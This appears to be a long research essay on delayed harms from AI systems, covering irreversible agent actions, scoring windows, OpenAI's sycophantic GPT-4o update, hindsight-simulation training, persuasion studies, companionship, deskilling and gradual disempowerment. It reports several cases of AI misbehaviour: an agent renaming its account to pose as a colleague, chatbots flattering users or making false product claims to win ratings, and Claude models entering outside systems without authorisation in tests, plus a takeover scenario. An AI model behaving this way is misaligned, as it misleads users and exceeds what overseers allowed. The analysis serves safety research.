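Restoring an AI agent to an earlier checkpoint cannot undo an email or a payment it has already sent. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

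Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause new harm, since the agent may repeat a payment that has already gone through. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching a unique key to each request so the recipient can recognise a repeat. But an agent may word the request differently the second time, and a key derived from the original wording would then not match.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that monitoring should be strictest where the stakes are high, the agent has wide powers, or its actions are irreversible, such as making financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages. It is easier to list irreversible actions in advance than to locate mistakes, so requiring a person to approve these actions seems more dependable than relying on a verifier to find the faulty step.

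Some actions can be made reversible with some thought. Moving files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them is usually a good rule, but it would not have freed any space on the full disk. The experiment needed a copy on another disk, kept for longer than the detection lag. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and someone looks for the experiment after 60, the backup will have been deleted too.

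### Runs that last for weeks

The longest run in Rahman and colleagues' data had 200 steps, and most were far shorter. Deployed agents already work on much larger projects, such as the compiler in the previous section, which Claude worked on for weeks. Vending-Bench, a benchmark cited by Wang and colleagues, gives some idea of the problems that arise in longer work. Agents manage a simulated vending business and process more than 20 million tokens, or word fragments, in a run. The individual decisions are simple, but every model tested had runs that went off course, for instance because the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

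It is unclear whether an agent is more or less likely to recover from an early mistake in a project that lasts for weeks. The agent has more time to encounter evidence of the mistake, but it also builds more work on it. A benchmark checks the result as soon as the run ends, whereas a defect in a real project can lie dormant for months after the task ends, like those in the previous section. By then the fault may be in any one of thousands of stored runs, and finding it requires the kind of search described in a later section.

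Checkpoints also become less useful as the delay grows. If an agent makes a mistake on the first day of a month-long project and someone discovers it on the last, going back to a clean checkpoint means discarding a month of mostly good work. The team would probably keep the work and repair it, which would require finding every later decision that relied on the mistake.

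## Training and testing chatbots on immediate reactions

Chatbot developers often judge a reply by how someone reacts on reading it, which is even sooner than benchmarks judge an agent's run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, people rate or compare replies, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If a reply pleases people when they read it but harms them a month later, their feedback doesn't reflect the harm.

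The evaluation window is the period after an action during which its results count towards its score. Suppose a chatbot has a habit of praising its users' plans. Each instance is worth +1 today but costs 5 after 30 days, when the plan fails. With a 7-day window, the habit scores +1. A developer can also count all results but give later ones less weight, which is called discounting. With a daily discount factor $\gamma$, the habit scores

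$$1 - 5\gamma^{30}$$

| Scoring method | Weighted later cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7-day window | 0 | +1 |
| 60-day window | 5 | −4 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 per day | 3.7 | −2.7 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 per day | 0.2 | +0.8 |

A daily discount factor of 0.9 halves the weight of a result with about every week of delay, while a factor of 0.99 halves it with about every ten weeks. The habit's gains and losses balance at a factor of about 0.948.

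Training makes higher-scoring replies more common, even if the chatbot doesn't intend this or represent the later cost. If a developer trains the model daily, and each round raises the odds of praise over a more honest reply by 10%, praise grows from half of all replies to about 95% by day 30, when the first cost appears. Costs outside the scoring window don't affect training, so more training on the same scores would only strengthen the habit of praising.

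### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

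OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

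The model also did well before launch on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users, the people who got the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other measures. A model trained to collect thumbs-ups will probably do well in a test that counts them, so the A/B result was weak independent evidence. None of the pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

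Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, adds that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model but was overruled after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

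By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The feedback delay was only about three days because people could recognise the flattery in a single reply, and because the company had just released a new version, which was the obvious likely cause. A gradual effect, such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot, would have been much harder to notice in three days.

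The previous version probably had a milder form of the same problem, so going back to it would not have fixed the problem completely. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (The Star, 2025) reports that in March, a month before the update, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

#### What OpenAI changed afterwards

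OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems, including sycophancy, block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also changed its training for GPT-5, released in August 2025, by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test where the latest GPT-4o had scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

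That large improvement did not require a longer window, because a grader can recognise flattery in the reply itself. But the method works only for behaviour that someone has already identified as harmful. OpenAI added sycophancy to its launch checks only after the April failure.

In its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) explains that the company cares less about time spent than about whether users got what they came for, but that it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Monthly returns cover a longer period than immediate reactions, but people who have become dependent on a chatbot also return, so the measure can't distinguish them from people the chatbot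 has helped.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) recount that platforms using recommender systems, which choose posts and videos for users, moved from counting clicks to measuring long-term retention, a change that often failed to reduce problems such as addiction and sometimes made them worse. They also find that chatbot training still relies mostly on real-time judgments of single replies.

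### Why ratings before the outcome reward misleading advice

Immediate ratings have a further weakness when people ask for advice, because the chatbot influences the beliefs on which they base the rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the problem with two expected values. Let $U(s)$ be how well a purchase turns out for the user if the facts are $s$. A user who rates the advice before the outcome is in effect estimating

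$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)]$$

where $b$ is what the user believes after the conversation. A chatbot can raise this value by finding a better product or by making the user too optimistic, and optimism is often easier to produce. A user who rates the advice afterwards replaces $b$ with what actually happened, which the chatbot's claims can no longer change.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow and can expose people to real harm, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), works as follows:

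1. A language model plays a customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer asks the chatbots of two shops for advice and decides whether to buy.
2. A simulator works out what happens next, for instance whether the television really has 8K resolution.
3. The customer learns this and only then chooses the chatbot that gave better service.
4. Training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely.

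Ordinary RLHF leaves out the second step. In one example, the chatbot had listings for three televisions. Two had 8K resolution and were priced at $1,860 and $1,438, while the listing for the third, at $1,010, did not specify its resolution. The version trained on immediate ratings recommended the third as the cheapest 8K model, while the version trained with hindsight recommended the one for $1,438.

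The researchers measured the customer's true benefit, or utility, separately from the ratings. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the $1,438 television scores 1 and the $1,860 one scores 0.77.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
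|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first chatbot's simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but their average utility was −0.71. Only purchases that do not meet the customer's requirement score below zero, so at least 71% of the customers must have made such a purchase.

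In the study with people, 200 participants each used one of two chatbots, both based on a different model from the one in the simulation. Before participants learned whether their product had the required feature, they gave the two chatbots nearly the same ratings. Afterward, the first chatbot's average rating fell by more than a point, while the second's hardly changed. The table counts a purchase as regretted if the buyer chose to return the product. This measure is unrelated to regret in learning theory.

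The effect is large, but the setting favoured the method. The purchases were imaginary, the whole study took about five minutes, and a single fact decided whether a product was suitable. The study therefore tests what people do when they know the outcome, without the months they might have to wait to learn it. The training also relied on simulated customers, whose preferences matched those of the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios. This is encouraging, but a simulator that matched the majority only 74% of the time would still do so in all ten scenarios about once in 20 attempts.

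Although both chatbots were trained only on shopping, the training also affected their results on a benchmark that measures made-up claims. Average accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training and fell to 0.43 with immediate ratings. Rewarding misleading sales talk may therefore make a model slightly less truthful on other tasks.

### Whether a simulated future is good enough

A simulator may predict the wrong outcome. Liang and colleagues reply that even an inaccurate simulator can remove the chatbot's incentive to mislead. The simulator can predict the outcome without access to the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by giving the customer false hopes.

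They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model predicted outcomes considerably less accurately, but the chatbot trained with it still reached a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 when trained with the larger simulator and −0.71 when trained on immediate ratings. In this setting, at least, the less accurate simulator still provided most of the benefit.

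But both simulators had information about which facts mattered. If nobody knows that a certain style of conversation makes people dependent after six months, a simulator will probably leave that harm out, just as the forecasts in Christiano's low-stakes argument might.

The reply also depends on hiding the conversation from the simulator. That is easy in a shop, where the outcome depends on what the customer bought. But when the conversation itself does the harm, as with flattery, the simulator needs it as input to predict the effect. The chatbot could then learn to produce conversations that the simulator wrongly rates as healthy, and the incentive to mislead would return in a different form.

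Liang and colleagues give an example of a false claim that even their shopping task did not expose. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight claimed that only one model had them, for $950, although another had them for $770. The customer got a suitable dishwasher and had no reason to complain, because they learned nothing in the simulation about the products they did not buy. Showing the customer all the options afterwards would have exposed the false claim, but few real buyers get that information.

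The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the simulated period grows, but the rate depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, results after the first 30 days carry almost three quarters of the total weight. The simulation has to cover about ten months to reduce that share to 5%, and the simulator's errors may well accumulate over such a period.

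### Asking again and waiting longer

Developers can also collect real delayed results, most simply by asking users for a second rating. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation with a chatbot, then asks again when they read a related email, such as a booking confirmation. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust ratings for the chatbot's replies changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it had been repealed.

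The direction of the change is plausible, but the study is too small to establish how large the change is. The result for trust (p = 0.045) would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing five qualities. The surveys may also have changed the ratings, since one participant said the repeated questions had made her more wary of the chatbot's affirming tone. 44 hours is still far too short to reveal the habit's penalty of 5, which comes after 30 days.

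Delayed ratings have the advantage of leaving the judgment to the user. Denton and colleagues point out that training for long-term welfare can become paternalistic, because what people want now may conflict with what a developer thinks is good for them. That objection is weaker when users make the later judgment themselves, although they may be unable to perceive some lasting effects.

To measure such effects, a company can keep a random group of users on the old version and compare them with everyone else months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a paper by Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), draws on a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities and describes several cases in which the long-term result differed from the short-term one. Facebook, for example, gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality checks, such as those against clickbait. After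 a month they were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

Most participants in the workshop thought that such reversals were rare. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. If the same were true of chatbots, short tests would be less of a problem than this section has suggested.

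This evidence is only partly reassuring because the platforms were mostly predicting business results, such as the number of daily users. If a chatbot makes people dependent on it, usage may be up after two weeks and up again after two years. The short test would correctly predict the result of the long one, but neither test would detect the harm. Companies also tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, so the long experiments they complete are not typical.

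Frequent updates also make it hard to trace a delayed effect to a particular version of a chatbot. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Comparing updated users with a group kept on the original model for that year would show the combined effect of all five updates, but not which one was responsible. To isolate a single update, the company would need to keep the versions before and after it running, without further changes, for as long as the effect takes to appear.

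### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A company that can't wait a year for each decision may use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for the later result it cares about. A surrogate index combines several early measurements into one prediction of that result. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) tested the approach on a California job training programme in *The Surrogate Index*. They could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years from employment in the first six quarters, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate.

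The method first uses old data, in which both the early and the late results are known, to learn how one predicts the other. It then applies this relationship to the early results of a new experiment. Suppose that among a chatbot's past users, 80% of those who were satisfied after a month were better off after a year, compared with 40% of the rest. A new version raises the share of satisfied users from 50% to 70%. The index predicts that the share who are better off will rise from 60% to

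$$0.7 \times 80\% + 0.3 \times 40\% = 68\%$$

This prediction is valid only if the early measurements capture everything about the new version that affects the late outcome. In symbols, the condition is

$$Y \perp A \mid S, X$$

where $Y$ is the late outcome, $A$ the version a user received, $S$ the early measurements and $X$ the user's background. Once an analyst knows $S$ and $X$, learning which version someone used must not improve the prediction of $Y$. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two further assumptions: that nothing hidden influences both the version people receive and their results, which random assignment ensures, and that early results predict late ones in the new experiment just as they did in the old data.

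Now suppose the new version satisfies people by flattering them, and only 50% of its satisfied users are better off after a year. The true share is then $0.7 \times 50\% + 0.3 \times 40\% = 47\%$. The index predicted a gain of 8 percentage points, but the real effect is a loss of 13. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and a later section describes a drug trial in which doctors drew a similarly wrong conclusion from an early measurement.

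Hidden causes in the old data can also bias the index. People with plenty of free time may use a service heavily this week and still be using it next year, which makes heavy use look more valuable than it is. Sigerson and colleagues report that in a 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, methods that relied on such non-experimental data often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, some with the wrong sign.

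An index can work well under favourable conditions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, a 2020 paper, checked one against a company's actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on the real figures. Choosing customers for an offer by their early revenue alone did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

#### How optimisation breaks the index

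An index that predicts well can stop predicting once people try to raise it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds a correlation between users' activity on day 7 and their activity on day 60. If a team then sends users a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will go up, but the notification doesn't change the habits that used to keep people active until day 60.

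Training a chatbot on the index would put the index under much more pressure than one team with a notification schedule would. Training tries a wide range of replies and reinforces whatever scores well, including replies that raise the early measurements without any later benefit. In Liang and colleagues' simulation, false claims about televisions had this effect. It is therefore safer to use the index only to test finished models. Even then, a company that tests 50 candidates and releases the highest-scoring one is partly selecting for errors in the index.

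*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, a 2023 paper on Netflix's experiments, argues that faster testing is worth some loss of reliability because it lets a company try more ideas. This makes sense for a streaming service, where a bad decision usually costs some revenue and the company can reverse it. The argument is less convincing when a bad decision changes what users believe or how they cope without the chatbot, because restoring the old model does not undo those changes.

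Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate an index without running some long experiments. Checking an index for outcomes after one year therefore takes at least a year. By then a chatbot company has probably replaced the model it used for the check, and has to assume that people respond to the new model in the same way.

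## Gradual effects on users' beliefs, skills and control

Most product tests end within weeks, so much of the evidence on AI's slower effects comes from researchers who followed up with the same people. They have tracked beliefs, loneliness and medical skill for between a week and about a year. Some changes faded, some lasted, and a few were still growing when the study ended.

### Effects that last and effects that grow

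An effect lasts if it remains after the exposure ends, and it grows if further exposure makes it larger. One conversation might permanently change a belief. A habit of turning to a chatbot for comfort might deepen every week but disappear soon after the person stops using it. Researchers need different study designs to show that an effect lasts and to show that it grows.

| Design | Can it show that an effect lasts? | Can it show that an effect grows? |
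|---|---|---|
| One session, a random control group and a later survey | Yes | No |
| Repeated use, a random control group and several surveys | Only if a survey follows the end of use | Yes, if the gap between the groups widens |
| Repeated use at randomly assigned doses, with several surveys | Only if a survey follows the end of use | Yes, and how it depends on the dose |
| Surveys of people who already use the product | It can only suggest it | It can only suggest it |

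Effects that grow over time are easier to miss in a short trial. If an effect grows by half a point a month and a trial can detect only differences of three points or more, the trial has to run for at least six months to detect it.

An effect that fades can also build up if people have another conversation before it has gone. Suppose each monthly conversation shifts an opinion by $e$ points, and a share $r$ of any shift survives until the next month. The shift just after a conversation then approaches

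$$e + er + er^2 + \dots = \frac{e}{1-r}$$

With a shift of 10 points and 40% surviving, that is about 16.7 points. The real figure is probably lower, because arguments people have already heard are likely to persuade them less.

### Persuasion after a month and after ten months

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for about eight minutes. A randomly chosen control group talked with the model about something unrelated. In the first of two studies, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten days and two months later, belief had not changed significantly from its level just after the conversation. Even if the 14% who did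 not answer the follow-up had all gone back to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

Those figures come from the original paper, whose data contained errors. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a notice from the publisher of *Science*, a code-merging mistake added stray rows to the public dataset, and the published analysis did not apply the screening rules as the paper described them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data in September 2026, two years after the first version. The corrected samples are 748 and 1,346 people, and the researchers still report a drop in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two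 independent experiments.

This lasting effect was probably good for the participants, since most such theories are false. But the same technique can also increase belief in them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against a theory that participants were unsure about. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, the models could raise average belief substantially as well as lower it. Participants who heard arguments for the theory rated the model as more informative than those who heard arguments against it, and they trusted AI more afterwards. Later corrections reversed the rise in belief, so the harm could be repaired once someone knew about it.

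Political opinions seem to drift back faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, who discussed political issues with a model instructed to persuade them. The control group had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up survey a month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

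In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, and used a control group that chatted with a model about a neutral topic. They surveyed 2,782 participants again after 5 to 10 months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In another experiment, a model persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but about four and a half months later the researchers detected no effect on a new donation.

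If opinions drifted back at a constant rate, a shift with 40% remaining after one month would have only about 0.01% remaining after ten. In the later experiments, 14% remained. The two papers used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the shift disappears in the first weeks and a small part lasts much longer. It is unclear why the conspiracy beliefs did not rebound in the same way. It may have helped that the model responded to the evidence each person had named, whereas voters keep hearing both sides of a political issue.

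None of these follow-ups tested what happens when a chatbot promotes the same view week after week, so they provide good evidence about how long an effect lasts but almost none about whether repetition strengthens it.

### Loneliness and dependence

Studies of AI companionship involve repeated use, but many lack a good comparison. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week became less lonely, but so did the control group. The chatbot users were significantly less lonely than the controls on four of the seven days. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited the chatbot with the whole improvement.

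In a larger trial, MIT and OpenAI gave about 1,000 people a chatbot for four weeks, with no comparison group that went without one. The trial compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice, as well as personal and non-personal tasks (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025). Participants ended the trial less lonely but also socialising less with other people, according to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which notes that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Heavier daily users were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, but people chose how much to use it, so dependence may well be both a cause and a result of heavy use.

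*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a three-week trial in which one group spent at least ten minutes a day with a companion chatbot and the other played word games. The researchers found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. After one and two weeks, the chatbot users reported a stronger wish to connect with others, which is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that chatbots replace friends. The trial provides little evidence about people who use a companion for hours a day or for years.

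The clearest sign of an effect that grows over time comes from a month-long experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. They measured, among other things, how distressed people would be to lose access to it. This separation distress rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week on average. It rose faster the more the model sought a relationship, though this difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking model, so developers can't assume that the most extreme version is the most worrying.

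A month is still a short time in which to observe gradual effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship use predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people dropped out. The study also had no random assignment, so the link may have another explanation. Someone who loses touch with friends for other reasons may turn to a chatbot and become unhappier at the same time. The finding is a reason to run a year-long randomised trial, which could test whether companionship use causes the lower well-being.

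### Doctors who work with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for and remove adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after doctors began using AI. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A missed adenoma may take years to become a cancer, so the detection rate serves as a surrogate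 outcome.

No comparable doctors worked without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres then had room for more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper does not report how long the doctors spent examining the bowel, which could strongly affect how much they find.

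One of the paper's figures also raises doubts. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found without any AI a few months earlier. Since AI usually raises detection, a change in the patients would explain the drop well. Doctors might also have become less attentive overall, and the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table gives the share of the doctors' 5,013 colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

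| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure for adenomas in Poland was 0.69, below that interval. A lasting loss as large as the Polish drop therefore looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths.

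Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The drop among the Polish doctors may have been a lapse of attention that lasts only while AI is part of the routine. Such a lapse could still harm patients on days without AI, such as during an outage, but would be much easier to reverse than a lost skill.

The Norwegian trial also has limitations. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which may have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both trials, told Scientific American that confirming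 the phenomenon will take more research. The most informative trial would probably randomly assign doctors, rather than dates, to work with or without AI, and test all of them without it every few months.

### Conversations that may weaken a user's judgment

There is no agreed measure of how well people run their own lives, as there is for skill in medicine, so Anthropic looked for warning signs in conversations with its chatbot Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million interactions from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that a conversation leads users to a distorted view of reality, to value judgments that are not really their own, or to actions that go against their values.

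About one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily, by the paper's estimate. Software development made up about 40% of the interactions and carried little risk. Because severe cases are so rare, small classification errors could greatly inflate the count. If the analysis wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 for severe reality distortion, false alarms would make up about two thirds of the cases in that category.

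Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with greater disempowerment potential. People who want confirmation that a relative is plotting against them, for example, may well be grateful to get it. A company that trained its model on such ratings would encourage disempowering behaviour, as OpenAI encouraged flattery in its GPT-4o update.

The analysis covers only what people and the chatbot wrote, but any harm would usually come later, outside the conversation. Anthropic could learn more by asking willing users from flagged conversations, and similar users from ordinary ones, how things had turned out after six months. Repeating the count every few months would also help, though a rising rate might only mean that people had begun to bring more personal problems to the chatbot.

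### Losing control in small steps

Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture even if no AI system ever seizes power and no single breakthrough occurs. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
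2. AI becomes better and cheaper at the work people do. An organisation that replaces people gains an advantage, and one that refuses may fall behind.
3. The less institutions need people, the less people have to bargain with. A strike achieves nothing at a company without staff.
4. Losses in one area lead to losses in others. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and those companies can pay for lobbying and media that favour them.
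5. By the time the overall result is obvious, people may no longer have the power to reverse it.

Each decision that reduces people's influence can be reasonable. If a hundred decisions each give away 1% of the influence people still have, about 37% of the original influence remains, and it would have been hard to organise a protest against any one decision. The attribution lag could be very long because there is no single fault to identify.

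Delay also does more damage here than in the cases described so far, because people lose the ability to correct the problem while they wait for evidence of it. A company that discovers an old bug can still fix it, even if the repair takes longer.

Paul Christiano, who later made the low-stakes argument, described a slow failure of this kind in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In this scenario, training makes AI systems very good at improving what people can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, but less good at achieving what people want, such as safety. At first, people notice when the two diverge and improve the measure. But these fixes accumulate until nobody understands the whole system, and human reasoning has less and less effect on where society is heading. The essay also describes a more abrupt danger, in which some AI systems learn to seek influence and a crisis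 sets off a series of failures.

A society that protected itself against one of these failures would remain exposed to the other. Christiano's version could happen even if institutions still needed people, because people would be making decisions based on the wrong numbers. Correcting those numbers would not prevent the failure Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which institutions no longer need people.

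### Replies, and evidence that would help to decide

Competition is one possible safeguard. A chatbot that leaves people worse off should lose them to a better one, and people could use one company's AI to check another's advice. This probably works for harms that customers can see, but in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, people rated misleading advice as highly as honest advice until they learned the outcome. Competition also drives the second step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since an organisation that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. Competition is therefore a much stronger safeguard for consumer products than for armies or labour markets.

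Institutions can also correct mistakes. Courts, elections and regulators have often restrained profitable technologies, though slowly. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these institutions are themselves at risk, so the outcome depends on how fast they act compared with how fast they weaken. Suppose a society takes 15 years to recognise the problem and act. People would still have 74% of their influence if they lost 2% of what remained each year, but only 21% if they lost 10%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, or whether influence can be expressed as a single number.

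*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while human influence declines. This assumption needs an argument, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power grids and enforceable contracts. If social decline damaged these, AI progress would slow and organisations would need people again. But the objection does not rule the scenario out, because institutions could become worse at serving people while remaining good at producing chips and electricity.

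A gradual change should leave measurable signs before it becomes irreversible. Economists can track the share of income that goes to workers, and organisations can record how often staff overrule an AI system. Both figures are ambiguous. Workers' share of income could fall while public payments keep everyone well off, and staff may overrule an AI system less often because it has improved. Planted errors, like those suggested earlier for training code reviewers, would help to show whether the system has improved or staff have become passive.

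The pessimists' view would be supported if a government or company tried to take back a task from AI and could not, or if policy responded less to voters wherever AI had replaced more workers. Optimists could point to voters who managed to restrict a profitable use of AI, or to employers who returned work to people without difficulty after AI produced poor results. A long period in which everything works well would be weak evidence for either side, because both expect one.

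Organisations can collect some of this evidence before a crisis. An office could switch off its AI systems for a week every year and measure how much work still gets done, much as the Norwegian researchers did with 13 doctors. If performance without AI fell each year while performance with it stayed excellent, the office would be growing more dependent on AI. Its managers would find out while they still had staff who remembered how to do the work.

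## Tracing late-discovered harm to an AI system's actions

If nobody noticed a one-time action by an AI system when it happened, the best evidence months later is usually a record of what the system did. An office can test how dependent it has become on its AI by switching it off, but no similar test exists for a single past action. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its records for harm from such actions.

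Anthropic began the search because OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what its staff found over the next few days. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
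|---|---|
| January | During a test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems without authorisation |
| April | The earliest of three similar incidents with other Claude models |
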